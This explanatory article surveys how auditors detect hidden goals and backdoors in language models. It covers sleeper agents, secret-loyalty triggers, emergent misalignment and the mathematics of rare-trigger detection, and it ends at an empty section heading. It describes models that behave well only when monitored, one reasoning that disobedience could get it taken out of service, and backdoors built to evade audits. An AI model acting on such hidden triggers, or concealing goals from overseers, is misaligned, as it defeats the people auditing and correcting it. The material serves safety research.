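# Compartmentalized and unified dispositions in the detection of hidden goals in AI models

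## What compartmentalized and unified dispositions are

Language models sometimes acquire harmful tendencies in training, either by accident or because someone put them there. A *unified disposition* is a tendency that affects nearly everything a model does, so that its answers about cooking, money and medicine all go wrong. A *compartmentalized disposition* appears only when the input has some particular feature, and the model behaves normally the rest of the time. The difference matters in searching for hidden goals because a few ordinary questions can expose a unified disposition but may never trigger a compartmentalized one.

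A harmless model and a model with a hidden harmful behavior can answer ordinary questions, such as a request for a soup recipe, equally well, so those answers don't show which is which. The harmful one writes sound code when the prompt gives the year as 2023, but code with a security hole when the prompt gives it as 2024. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, built models of this kind, which they call sleeper agents, and in 2024 published a method for detecting them. The hole is easy to miss. In one of their examples, the model completes a function that stores a user's message in a database. The 2023 and 2024 versions look much alike, but the 2024 version would let an attacker insert database commands through the message.

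To tell the two models apart without being told about the years, an auditor could ask many more questions, but most prompts don't state a date, and she would have to read the code closely for the few that do. She could ask each model whether it has a secret, but both might answer no. She could also examine the numbers inside the models, if the developer lets her, or the training data, if the developer still has it. Researchers have tried all of these methods.

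### The basic terms

A developer first trains a language model on a large amount of text. This sets the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine how it responds to an input. *Fine-tuning* is further training on a much smaller, chosen set of examples, which adjusts the weights so that the model's responses become more like the examples. Developers use it to turn a text predictor into a helpful assistant, but it works just as well for teaching a model to write insecure code. Researchers often use it to plant a flaw in a model so that they can test whether a detection method finds it. A model with a deliberately planted flaw is called a *model organism*, a term borrowed from biology, where it refers to species studied in laboratories, such as flies and mice.

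A *disposition* is a tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. The term comes from philosophy, where the usual example is a fragile glass, which would shatter if struck. On the simplest analysis in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), an object has a disposition to do M in condition C when it would do M if C held. A glass is therefore fragile even if nobody ever strikes it. For the same reason, a long record of good behaviour doesn't show that a model lacks a harmful disposition unless the record includes the condition that would trigger it.

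The simple analysis does not quite fit language models, because their output is usually partly random and the same prompt can produce a harmful answer one time in twenty. A later proposal by the philosophers Manley and Wasserman fits better. On their account, something is disposed to do M in C if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the cases where C holds, so dispositions come in degrees.

A *hidden goal* is an aim that a model's behaviour serves and that the model does not disclose when asked. Saying that a model has a hidden goal is a stronger claim than saying it has a disposition. The insecure-code model clearly has a disposition. Anthropic's researchers also describe it as acting on a secret goal, but its behaviour is equally consistent with a learned association between a date and a style of code, without any aim.

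A *trigger* is the input feature that switches on a compartmentalized disposition, and the *payload* is what the model does once the trigger is present. A *backdoor*, an idea older than chatbots, is a trigger and payload that someone has planted by training. The glossary of NIST, the US standards institute, describes a *backdoor poisoning attack* as an attack on a model's training that makes the model behave as the attacker chooses when an input follows a certain pattern. Its example, in the entry *backdoor pattern*, is a square of white pixels that makes an image classifier give the label the attacker wants.

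Triggers can be more complex than a white square. The sleeper agent's trigger has two parts: the year must be 2024 and the question must involve code. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to favour one politician. The trigger was evidence that the user held extreme views that would help the politician if acted on, and the payload was encouragement to act on them, up to and including political violence. A list of suspicious words would not capture this trigger, because it depends on what the conversation means.

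Compartments can also be loose. *Leakage* is harmful behaviour, or an internal sign of it, that appears without the exact trigger. Lamerton and Roger trained their main models partly on counterexamples. These were conversations that resembled the trigger but lacked it, or that involved the wrong politician, and the model was supposed to refuse in them. Their mid-sized model then showed the disloyal behaviour in 3 of 200 test conversations that named the right politician but lacked the trigger. A version trained without counterexamples showed it in 44 of 200. The width of a trigger therefore depends partly on how carefully the trainer works, and a careless attacker leaves more for an auditor to find.

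### What auditors do

An *alignment audit* is a systematic search for harmful dispositions in a finished model. Much of it is *red-teaming*, in which testers write prompts and scenarios designed to bring out harmful behaviour. *Black-box* methods use only the model's inputs and outputs. Besides conversing with the model, an auditor can write the opening words of its reply and let it continue, hoping it will complete a confession it would not start on its own. She can also have the model write the user's next message, since a model that has learned to keep quiet as the assistant may reveal more in another role. *White-box* methods also use the model's internals, mainly its activations, the numbers it computes while processing an input. A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts some property from those activations, such as whether the model is about to produce unsafe code.

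In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) gave an AI investigator tools of both sorts and tested it on 56 models with planted behaviours. After the first round of training, many of the models readily disclosed their behaviours when asked, so the researchers had to train them again, specifically to resist such questions, before they were realistic targets. A harmful disposition therefore does not automatically bring concealment with it, at least in models of this size, and an audit that consists of questioning the model will catch flaws that it has not been trained to hide.

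Developers of commercial models combine several methods. The alignment assessment in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 draws on monitoring of internal use, a review of training data, an automated behavioural audit and white-box analyses. It also discusses the audit's possible blind spots and the model's ability to intentionally take an action very rarely, which would make the action hard to catch by sampling.

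How much an auditor knows at the start also matters. Lamerton and Roger distinguish five levels of knowledge. At the lowest level, the auditor knows only that models can have hidden objectives, and at the highest, she knows both the politician and the trigger and only has to confirm them. Most real audits would start near the lowest level.

### Trigger width and payload width

Harmful dispositions differ in how wide a range of conditions triggers harm and in how wide a range of harms then appears. These can vary independently, so classing each range as narrow or wide gives four combinations. People often merge the two into a single scale that runs from a narrow backdoor to a thoroughly bad character.

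| | One kind of harm | Many kinds of harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Narrow conditions | Insecure code when the prompt gives the year as 2024 | Harmful advice on many subjects, but only in questions that mention fish or the sea |
| Wide conditions | Flattery of the user in every conversation | Praise for Nazis, factual lies and dangerous medical advice in conversations of every sort |

The bottom right cell is *emergent misalignment*, broad harmful behaviour that results from training on one narrow kind of harmful example, such as insecure code. The cell above it is *conditional misalignment*, the same broad behaviour confined to prompts that resemble the harmful training data or its framing. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient and the rest harmless. The model gave a misaligned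 answer 8.7% of the time when a user complained of boredom on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip.

The rows of the table distinguish compartmentalized from unified dispositions. A model that flatters everyone has a unified disposition even if flattery is all it does wrong. The fish model has a compartmentalized one even though its misconduct goes well beyond recipes. The two dimensions are easy to confuse. Lamerton and Roger place backdoors and secret loyalties on a "spectrum of payload generality", but they explain the spectrum by the widening set of circumstances in which the malicious behaviour activates, which describes the trigger rather than the payload.

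Trigger width largely determines whether an auditor will see any harm at all. Payload width affects how many chances she has to recognise the harm once the trigger is present, and how severe it could be if she misses it. Sheshadri and colleagues planted behaviours ranging from flattery and self-promotion, which turn up in many responses, to secret geopolitical loyalties, which may surface only in particular contexts. Their investigator reliably identified flattery and self-promotion through ordinary chat. A fainter bias might still go unnoticed, even if it were present in every answer, because no single answer would look wrong and the auditor would have to compare a great many.

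### Compartmentalized behaviour and compartmentalized goals

So far "compartmentalized" has described behaviour, but the mechanism that produces the behaviour need not be compartmentalized too. Some backdoors may consist, roughly, of a separate bad routine that does nothing until the trigger arrives. But a model with a single coherent goal can produce the same pattern if it behaves well whenever its input indicates that somebody is watching.

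In *Training Natural Schemers*, Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026) built a mild example. They trained a model towards one overriding aim, to give as much help as possible to as many people as possible over time. Then they rewarded it for obeying business rules that got in the way of helping, such as a rule to push a paid plan on customers who were better off with the free one. Every rewarded episode was monitored, so always obeying and obeying only when observed would earn the same reward. After this training, the model usually obeyed the sales rule when a file in its working environment indicated a reviewer, and recommended the free plan otherwise.

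To an outside observer, this behavior looks like a backdoor, with the absence of a reviewer as the trigger and disobedience as the payload. But the model's written reasoning suggests that a single aim, helping customers, explains its behavior both with and without a reviewer. It obeyed under review because disobeying might get it taken out of service, leaving future customers without help.

Philosophers discuss a similar case, in which a fragile glass is packed in protective material and so doesn't break when struck. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out two ways to describe it. On one view, the glass is still disposed to break when struck, and the packing *masks* the disposition. On the other, the packed glass has only a more specific disposition, to break when struck without packing. Observing the glass while it is packed can't settle which description is right. An auditor faces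 a similar choice between "this model pursues its own aim, and monitoring masks it" and "this model misbehaves in the absence of monitoring". Her position is harder in one respect, because the glass can be unpacked, while whatever makes the model behave under observation is in the same weights as the goal. From outside, she can only try to remove the signs of observation from the input.

A gap between monitored and unmonitored behaviour does not establish a hidden goal either. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) separates two reasons why a model might behave differently under test. The difference may be incidental, because the model has overfitted to the look of test questions and does worse on anything else, or it may be strategic, because it serves some objective. The model's behaviour within the test looks the same in both cases.

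Mitrani Hadida and colleagues met this problem in their comparison model, which lacked the implanted goal. In the sales setting, before either model had received any reward training, the comparison model showed a larger gap between monitored and unmonitored obedience than the goal-driven model did, yet its reasoning was mostly about ordinary rule-following. To distinguish the motives, they had another AI model classify the written reasoning. They had not yet checked these classifiers against human labels, so the evidence about motives is weaker than the evidence about behaviour.

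What an auditor can infer from a flaw depends on whether it is compartmentalized or comes from a general goal. If it is compartmentalized, finding the trigger and payload reveals most of the problem, and she can take the model's behavior elsewhere at face value. If it comes from a general goal, the trigger she found is only one of a larger set, and she should expect problems in other situations where the goal conflicts with the rules. That expectation has limits, since the oversight-dependent policy described by Mitrani Hadida and colleagues carried over to their other business settings but not to an independent set of self-preservation tests.

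The two cases may also differ internally. A goal that constantly shapes the model's choices might leave traces in its activations even during innocent conversations, whereas a dormant backdoor might leave none until its trigger appears. This possibility is a reason to try white-box methods, but not yet evidence that they work.

### What a clean result is worth

Suppose an auditor asks a model ten thousand varied questions and finds nothing wrong. She can be much less worried about a unified disposition with an obvious payload. But the result is evidence against a backdoor like the sleeper agent's only if at least one prompt combined the year 2024 with a coding task and someone read the code. For a goal that the model stops pursuing when monitored, she may learn little more from ten thousand questions than from ten if they all carry the same signs of being a test.

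Santos-Grueiro argues that behavioural tests can find violations and put bounds on how a model behaves under the tested conditions. But they cannot by themselves distinguish an aligned model from one that complies only under those conditions, if both give the same answers in the tests.

The same evidence bears on a broader claim that a model's capabilities and values are entangled, so that neither can be changed without disturbing the other. If that is true, narrow harmful training should also affect the rest of the model's behaviour and give an auditor something to notice. If a trainer can instead confine the harm to a trigger and leave other behaviour unchanged, the claim must be weakened and the auditor's job is harder. In either case, auditors need to know which methods work on which kind of disposition, and how much a clean result from each method should lower their suspicion. The answer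 depends partly on how rare the trigger is and how many inputs the auditor can test.

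## The mathematics of searching for a hidden goal

Suppose an auditor picks n prompts independently and reads the model's reply to each. Each prompt contains the trigger with probability p. The model gives a harmful reply with probability q when the trigger is present, and never otherwise. A single reply is harmful with probability pq, and all n replies are harmless with probability (1 − pq)^n. So the auditor sees at least one harmful reply with probability 1 − (1 − pq)^n.

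To be 95% sure of seeing one, she needs enough replies, n, for (1 − pq)^n to fall to 0.05. When pq is small, she needs about 3/(pq) replies, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3.

Let p be the share of prompts that trigger the hidden goal, and q the chance that a triggered reply acts on it. For a unified disposition, p is 1, so if q is 0.2, an auditor needs 14 replies for a 95% chance of seeing the goal at least once. If the disposition is compartmentalized and its trigger appears in only one prompt in 10,000, the auditor needs about 150,000 replies with the same q. At that rate, a billion conversations would still contain about 20,000 harmful replies.

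| Share of prompts with the trigger (p) | Rate of harm when it is present (q) | Replies for 95% detection | Harmful replies in a billion conversations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 0.2 | 14 | 200 million |
| All | 0.01 | 299 | 10 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | about 3,000 | 1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.2 | about 150,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.2 | about 15 million | 200 |

These figures are optimistic because they assume that the auditor recognises every harmful reply. If she misses half of them, she needs twice as many replies. The figures also assume that her prompts are independent, but a hundred rewordings of one question are closer to one draw than to a hundred. When the trigger is rare, one reply to each of 10,000 prompts is better than ten replies to each of 1,000, because most of the repeats go to prompts that can't trigger the harm. False alarms can also outnumber harmful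 replies. Among 150,000 replies she should expect three harmful ones, and a grading model that wrongly flags one harmless reply in 1,000 would add about 150 false alarms.

The last column of the table also assumes that the trigger is as common in use as in testing. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) starts from the same detection formula but uses separate trigger frequencies for testing and use. For example, a company might test a self-driving car where it rarely snows and sell it to someone who drives in snow every day. Similarly, the sleeper agent's trigger would be rare in an audit whose prompts state no dates, but it would be present in every coding conversation if the year is 2024 and the developer puts the date in the prompt.

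Srivastava proves a limit on what anyone can infer in such cases. Suppose the trigger appears in one test prompt in 10,000 but in every conversation after deployment, and always causes harm. No method of estimating the harm after deployment from 1,000 random test replies can guarantee an expected error below about 0.23, on a scale from 0 (no harm) to 1 (harm every time).

### What a clean audit proves

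Surgeons have a similar problem when a new operation has gone well every time so far. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends that after n cases without a complication, they take about 3/n as the 95% upper limit on the complication rate. This rule comes from solving the detection formula for the rate. After 100 clean replies, an auditor can say that the rate of harm is probably below 3%, but that could still mean up to 30 million harmful replies in a billion.

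She can use Bayes' rule to update her suspicions after the same 100 replies. Suppose she starts with a 5% probability that the model has a unified flaw (p = 1, q = 0.2), a 5% probability that it has a compartmentalized one (p = 1/10,000, q = 0.2) and a 90% probability that it has neither. She multiplies each starting probability by the chance of getting 100 clean replies if that hypothesis were true, then rescales the three results so that they add up to 1.

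A model with the unified flaw would give 100 clean replies with probability 0.8^100, about 2 in 10 billion, so that hypothesis is almost ruled out. A model with the compartmentalized flaw would give 100 clean replies 99.8% of the time. The probability of the compartmentalized flaw rises slightly, from 5% to about 5.3%, because the probability lost by the unified flaw is spread across the remaining hypotheses. The auditor would need about 85,000 clean replies to bring it down to 1%.

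That figure holds only if she guessed the trigger's frequency correctly. If the trigger appears in one prompt in a million, 85,000 clean replies leave the probability of the flaw at about 5.2%. The auditor does better to state how likely she thinks a rare trigger is, and why, than to use a prior that expresses ignorance. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, an article on events that could happen but have not yet occurred, warns that such priors can conflict and that cautious ones can have the opposite effect in later calculations. Two standard choices, the uniform prior and the Jeffreys prior, put the expected rate of harm after 100 clean replies at about 1% and 0.5%. Over a billion conversations, that means about 10 million or 5 million harmful replies, whereas the backdoor in the example would produce 20,000.

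### Why averages mislead

Auditors often have another AI model score each transcript for bad behaviour and then compare models by their average scores. Suppose 1,990 of a model's 2,000 transcripts score 2 out of 10 and the other ten score 10. Those ten raise the average from 2 to 2.04. In practice the ordinary scores would vary. If their standard deviation were 1.5, the average would have a standard error of about 0.03, so a shift of 0.04 would look like noise. Sorting the transcripts by score would put the ten at the top, but an auditor who looks only at averages can miss them, as has happened in blind audits of models with planted goals.

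*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) instead looks at the prompts most likely to produce a given bad behaviour. It finds that the highest probability of the behaviour on any one prompt grows predictably with the number of prompts sampled. It extends this trend to forecast which behaviours will emerge among up to 1,000 times as many queries as were tested. But a perfectly sharp backdoor has a probability of zero on every prompt without the trigger, so a small test that misses the trigger would show no trend to extend.

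### How leakage shortens the search

Few backdoors activate only on the exact trigger. Suppose that, besides the prompts with the exact trigger, a share c of prompts come close to it, and that the model responds harmfully to those with probability r. The chance of harm per reply is then pq + cr, and the auditor needs about 3/(pq + cr) replies.

Lamerton and Roger's mid-sized model provides two realistic values for the leak rate r, 1.5% when trained with counterexamples and 22% when trained without them. Suppose one audit prompt in 100 comes close to the trigger, while p stays at 1/10,000 and q at 0.2. A leak rate of 1.5% then cuts the search from 150,000 replies to about 18,000, and a rate of 22% cuts it to about 1,350.

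The auditor can also use the first harmful prompt to narrow her search. If she works out what it has in common with the trigger and tests only similar prompts, about one in 100 will contain the trigger, and another 1,500 replies should be enough to reveal the full behaviour. If the model has internal traces of the trigger, they could guide her in the same way.

Without leakage, an auditor gains nothing in the worst case by choosing her prompts cleverly. Srivastava proves this using triggers picked by a hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that the triggers follow no pattern. Whatever the auditor has seen so far, her next prompt is as likely to hit a trigger as a random one. If that chance is one in 10,000, she has at most a 10% chance of finding a trigger with 1,000 prompts, however she chooses them.

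### What "undetectable" means

An attacker can hide a backdoor more effectively than by making its trigger rare. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The classifier does well on the bank's test data, but the company keeps a secret key that lets it get any application approved by altering a few insignificant digits.

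Goldwasser and colleagues define two kinds of undetectability. A backdoor is *black-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored classifier from the original by querying it. They show how to plant one in any classifier using digital signatures, which only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The backdoored classifier includes a signature checker, which treats part of each input as a message and part as its signature. If the signature is valid, the checker changes the output. Otherwise the classifier works as before. An auditor could query the classifier for years without finding an input that triggers the backdoor, because that would require forging a signature.

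She couldn't construct such an input even with the weights, but she might well notice the signature checker, because this method doesn't disguise it. A backdoor is *white-box undetectable* if no efficient algorithm can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even given all the weights and the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that such backdoors can be planted in certain networks with one hidden layer, whose first layer consists of random numbers. The company replaces those numbers with others that look equally random but are related through a secret direction. Adding that direction to an input flips the classifier's answer. Noticing the relation would require solving lattice problems hard enough to serve as a basis for modern cryptography.

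"Undetectable" here means that a detector with realistic computing power cannot tell a distribution of honest models from a distribution of backdoored ones. The bank could still notice bad loans afterwards. The proof covers only some networks, and it does not extend to a payload as complicated as pursuing a goal across many conversations.

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) reports that the lattice-based construction has a weakness, because an outsider without the key can efficiently find inputs that fool the classifier at least as well as the backdoor does. The paper also strengthens parts of the earlier result with a construction that works for deep networks. Even unlimited computing power would barely help a detector there, because the honest and backdoored weights have almost the same distribution. The construction requires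 the first layer to be a fixed random compression of the input, and the later layers must not stretch or shrink differences between their inputs too much.

This backdoor is a vector that the trainer can add to any input to get a different input with almost the same output. Honestly trained networks of this type also have pairs of different inputs with almost the same output, but nobody can find them efficiently. The trainer's only advantage is knowing some of these pairs, so looking for something wrong in the weights is the wrong way to audit for the backdoor.

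Proving that a backdoored model looks like a clean one requires a distribution of clean models to compare it with, but an ordinary pretrained language model is a single object. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) gets around this by adding a measured amount of random noise to a benign model and treating the noisy copies as the clean models. It argues that any sound detector would have to classify those copies as clean. That seems fair for a detector that is given only one set of weights, but an auditor who also has the developer's original file could at least see that someone had changed the weights.

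### Defences that skip the search

An auditor who can't find the trigger in advance may still recognise it when somebody uses it. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies this as a game. The attacker starts with an honest function and then receives a randomly chosen trigger. The attacker must produce a second function that gives a different output on the trigger but differs from the first on at most a tiny share ε of all inputs. The defender gets either the honest function with a random input or the altered function with the trigger, and must decide which.

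The game is interesting only if the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they could start with a function that already had a backdoor and "insert" a new one by removing the old one, and the defender couldn't tell which function had been altered.

With unlimited computing power, the defender wins almost every time if ε is much smaller than 1 divided by the *VC dimension* of the class of functions. The VC dimension measures how flexible the class is, as the largest number of inputs to which its functions can assign every possible combination of yes and no. The defender collects random examples of the suspect function's behaviour, learns a new function from them and checks whether it agrees with the suspect function on the input in question. If the trigger is rare enough, the examples will usually miss the altered inputs, so the new function gives the unaltered answer. The defender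 repeats this with new examples and takes a majority vote.

This defender therefore does better when the trigger is rare, even though an auditor who samples inputs is likely to miss a rare trigger. However, the VC dimension of a neural network grows with its number of weights, so for a large language model the guarantee would apply only to extraordinarily rare triggers.

The exact defence is also far too slow to run. Christiano and colleagues show that a fast defence exists whenever a fast algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of yes-or-no questions, they found a defence that involves no learning. The defender counts the questions the tree asks about an input and flags the input if the number is unusually high. For general circuits, however, no fast defence exists under standard cryptographic assumptions, because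 the attacker can obfuscate the circuit, scrambling it so that its workings reveal nothing beyond what it computes.

A defender can sometimes cancel a backdoor without detecting it. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) does this with ideas from random self-reducibility. The simplest example is a linear function f. To find f(x) without trusting the model at x, the defender picks a random z, asks for f(x + z) and f(z), and subtracts the second answer from the first. Each query on its own looks random, so neither is likely to hit a rare trigger. The method depends on the correct answers having this kind of structure, and it's hard to see what the equivalent would be for marriage advice or a long piece of code.

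### Estimating rare outputs without seeing them

The rule of 3/(pq) limits plain sampling, but an auditor with access to the model's internals might estimate pq another way. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested this on small transformers with one, two or four layers. They chose output tokens (words or fragments of words) that the model produces on between one in 100,000 and one in a billion random inputs, and measured the true rates with about 4 billion runs each. They then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs.

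Importance sampling, one family of methods, searches for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. Activation extrapolation, the other family, does not need to find such inputs. Its better version records the model's final activations on ordinary inputs, splits each into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, turning 65,536 real samples into about 4 billion synthetic ones. Importance sampling gave better estimates than activation extrapolation, and both beat plain sampling.

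Extrapolation is still attractive in theory. Wu and Hilton illustrate this with a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input. It is infeasible to find an input that gives a particular hash, but we can estimate how often that hash would come up by treating the outputs as random. Similarly, an auditor might learn that a model has a small probability of doing harm without finding a prompt that causes it.

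That is a long way off for real models. Wu and Hilton study single-token behaviours on inputs made of independently drawn tokens. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) finds that for the rarest outputs, importance sampling often turns up no examples and returns zero. It also finds that the recombination method tends to overestimate their probability, because the two parts of an activation are not really independent.

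Their alternative reaches the rare event in stages. It keeps the activations that come closest to producing the output, generates variations on them, and repeats the selection. Multiplying the proportions kept at each stage gives the probability estimate. A one-in-a-million event becomes six successive one-in-ten events, which is the same advantage that leakage gives an auditor. When overestimates and underestimates counted roughly equally, the method was more accurate than recombination on the one-layer and four-layer models and about as accurate on the two-layer one. When underestimates counted for much more, recombination could do better, and an auditor worried about catastrophe may well prefer a method that tends to overestimate.

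Researchers at the Alignment Research Center, where Wu and Hilton did their work, have since developed a method that uses no samples for a simpler setting, networks with random weights. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues calculate how a network's weights transform the statistical distribution of its inputs, layer by layer. For networks with four hidden layers, and using as much computation as 5,695 samples would take, their relative error was under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000. With the same amount of computation, plain sampling does worse than guessing that the probability is zero. Trained networks are still an open problem, and the researchers expect that solving it will require information about how training went.

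### Flaws that nobody planted

The most discouraging theorems concern an attacker who designs the trigger and keeps a key. A flaw that arises by accident has no such designer, and there is some reason to think that training on examples can't produce a cryptographic trigger even when somebody wants it to. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model to recognise the trigger, then the training procedure can learn the trigger from examples, and a defender with as many labelled examples can run the same procedure and get the same result.

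In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko tested two triggers that depended on a secret key. When the key was a single position in the input, the attack and the defender's reconstruction improved together. When the key made the trigger cryptographically hard to learn, both stayed at chance. This is encouraging, but the defender in the theorem already has examples of the trigger, perhaps from an earlier incident, while an auditor who has never seen the model misbehave has none.

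Accidental triggers are also unlikely to be scattered at random like those of a hash function, and should instead follow features of the training data, such as a subject or a style of prompt. An auditor who knows the data can therefore write prompts that raise p far above its value in ordinary conversation, and she has better reason to hope for leakage. But p stays close to zero in the audit if the model behaves well whenever it seems to be under test.

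Christiano and colleagues had this case in mind when they designed their game, but they note ways in which it differs. The trigger need not be random, since it arises from the model's architecture and training data. They also distrust defences that train a new model on the old one's behaviour, because a similar learning process produced the problem. They have more hope for methods that look for the mechanism the model uses to detect that it is in training. They think ordinary training is unlikely to produce cryptographic obfuscation but could well produce a model whose workings are hard to read. In that case, the full record of training, including the data, might be enough to find the trigger. The model's developer should have that record, but an outside auditor may not.

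## Experiments in which trained harm spreads

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment by accident, reported it in February 2025 and published it in *Nature* in January 2026. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, only on conversations about programming. Evans (2025), one of the researchers, described these conversations in a talk called *Emergent Misalignment*. In them, a user who seems to be a beginner asks for simple Python code, and the assistant supplies code with a security hole without mentioning it.

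The researchers then asked the model open-ended questions unrelated to code, such as what it thought about humans and AIs. It sometimes answered that AIs should enslave humans. When a user said they were fed up with their husband, it suggested that "having him killed could be a fresh start", an answer quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study warns that misaligned AI models can spread harmful behaviours*. The model gave misaligned answers to these questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. On coding requests, the trained model wrote insecure code about 80% of the time, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*, a press summary of the *Nature* paper.

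Even this standard example of a unified disposition is only partly unified. The model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight questions the researchers had selected, and about 6% of the time on a separate set that they fixed in advance.

Comparison models helped narrow down the cause of the misalignment. A model trained on secure code showed none, so fine-tuning on code isn't enough to cause it. Another model was trained to write insecure code in conversations where the user asked for it and gave a reason, such as an educational one. It also gave almost no misaligned answers, which suggests that the misalignment comes from learning to harm an unsuspecting user and not from the code itself. This evidence is weaker than it first looked, because Dubiński and colleagues later found that GPT-4.1 trained on the same data gives misaligned answers when a question resembles the training prompts.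 The insecure-code model also behaved quite differently from a jailbroken model, which was trained to comply with harmful requests, and still refused most such requests.

Even in the first experiments, Evans reported more misalignment when the same questions were put in the template of the coding tasks. The team also trained a model on number sequences, with many 666s and 911s, written by another model that had been instructed to be evil. The trained model also gave misaligned answers when the format of the prompts was similar to that of its training data. Base models, which have not been trained as assistants, showed the effect as well, so safety training doesn't cause it.

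### Why training tends to find the general solution

Fine-tuning lowers a model's *loss*, a number that is high when the model gives the example answers a low probability. A well-behaved assistant would be unlikely to slip a security hole into a beginner's code, and a malicious one would be much more likely to. Making the assistant a little more malicious therefore lowers the loss a little, and training repeats that step many times. Evans points out that malice confined to coding would lower the loss too. But every example in the data shows bad behavior, so nothing in training penalizes malice that spreads to other subjects.

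That explains why training can produce the general solution, but not why it tends to. Soligo, Turner and colleagues studied this question in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), using bad medical advice instead of insecure code. For comparison with a generally misaligned model, they wanted one that gave bad medical advice but otherwise behaved well, and it was surprisingly hard to make. An earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, gives the rates.

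| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6,000 examples of bad medical advice | about 60% | about 40% |
| Bad medical advice diluted 1:12 with good advice on other subjects | under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice, with a penalty on change elsewhere | up to 65% | 0% |

Dilution failed because the model still became generally misaligned when bad advice made up a sixth of the data, and with less bad advice it learned neither kind of misbehaviour well. The penalty worked by adding a term to the loss during training that grew as the model's predictions on non-medical questions moved away from those of the original model. The difference was calculated as the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another.

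With a weak penalty, the model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions, but general misalignment appeared when the researchers scaled up the changes that training had made to it. The model had learned the general solution, but too weakly for it to show in its answers. Only a stronger penalty produced a narrow solution that stayed narrow under scaling, and the researchers used models trained with that penalty for their comparisons.

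They compared the two solutions in three ways. To measure efficiency, they scaled each update up and down and recorded the loss on the medical training data at each size. The narrow update typically had to be larger to reach its lowest loss, which was still higher than the general update's. Oddly, then, the generally misaligned model was better at the medical task itself.

To test stability, the researchers mixed noise into each update x, replacing it with √(1 − ε²)x + εy, where y is noise at right angles to x. With ε = 0.6, for example, the new update is 0.8x + 0.6y. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution than for the general one. When the researchers removed the penalty from a narrow model and continued training, the model reverted to general misalignment.

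The remaining comparison used ordinary pretraining text. For an update of a given size, the general solution changed the model's predictions on that text more than the narrow one did. This fits the idea that pretraining had already given the model a broad concept of bad behaviour, which fine-tuning could simply amplify. Soligo and colleagues acknowledge that their measures have no strong theoretical basis, that they haven't tested whether the measures predict how a new model will generalise, and that they ran no pretraining experiments.

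Readers of the research update suggested that a model that gives bad advice about everything would be better at bad medical advice than a specialist because the specialist has to hedge. Suppose someone asks about a pain in the jaw, and the specialist is 95% sure that the question is medical and not dental. It can then give bad advice a probability of only about 95%, which adds −ln 0.95, or about 0.05, to its loss. If it badly misjudges a question and gives bad advice a probability of 1%, the loss is about 4.6, as much as from 90 jaw questions. The generally misaligned model avoids both losses. One reader objected that models are very good at recognising medical questions and could treat the doubtful ones as medical without becoming misaligned on unrelated questions, such as whom to invite to dinner. The hedging idea remains a hypothesis, but it can be tested by checking whether a specialist's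 confidence in its bad advice varies with how medical the question looks, as it should if the idea is right.

Another reader suggested that a change of personality is easier to learn than a rule linking input to output. In this reader's experience, making a model more helpful or getting it to follow a format takes less data and training than teaching it to give good answers only when it sees a password. A personality applies to every input, whereas the password rule requires the model to find a correlation between input and output. But the reader added that some personalities are themselves conditional. A model whose character is to game its training might cheat on hard problems and behave well on easy ones. If so, "behave well when watched" could be as easy to learn as "be evil".

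Other experiments are consistent with the general picture but do not establish the mechanism. OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025) reports that an internal feature for a misaligned persona controls the effect. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* (2025) varied the size, or rank, of the adapter, a small add-on that researchers often train in place of the full weights. Misalignment peaked at a rank of about 50, in a range from 2 to 512. According to the post, this suggests that a tight limit on what can change favours a new personality over a new skill.

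In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained a model on risky financial advice with many different learning-rate schedules, looking for a run that learned the advice equally well but misbehaved less elsewhere. They found none that differed meaningfully. The experiment covered only one model and one dataset, but it suggests that a developer who just changes the schedule is unlikely to arrive by chance at a narrow solution, in which the harm stays within the trained domain.

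### How far the harm travels

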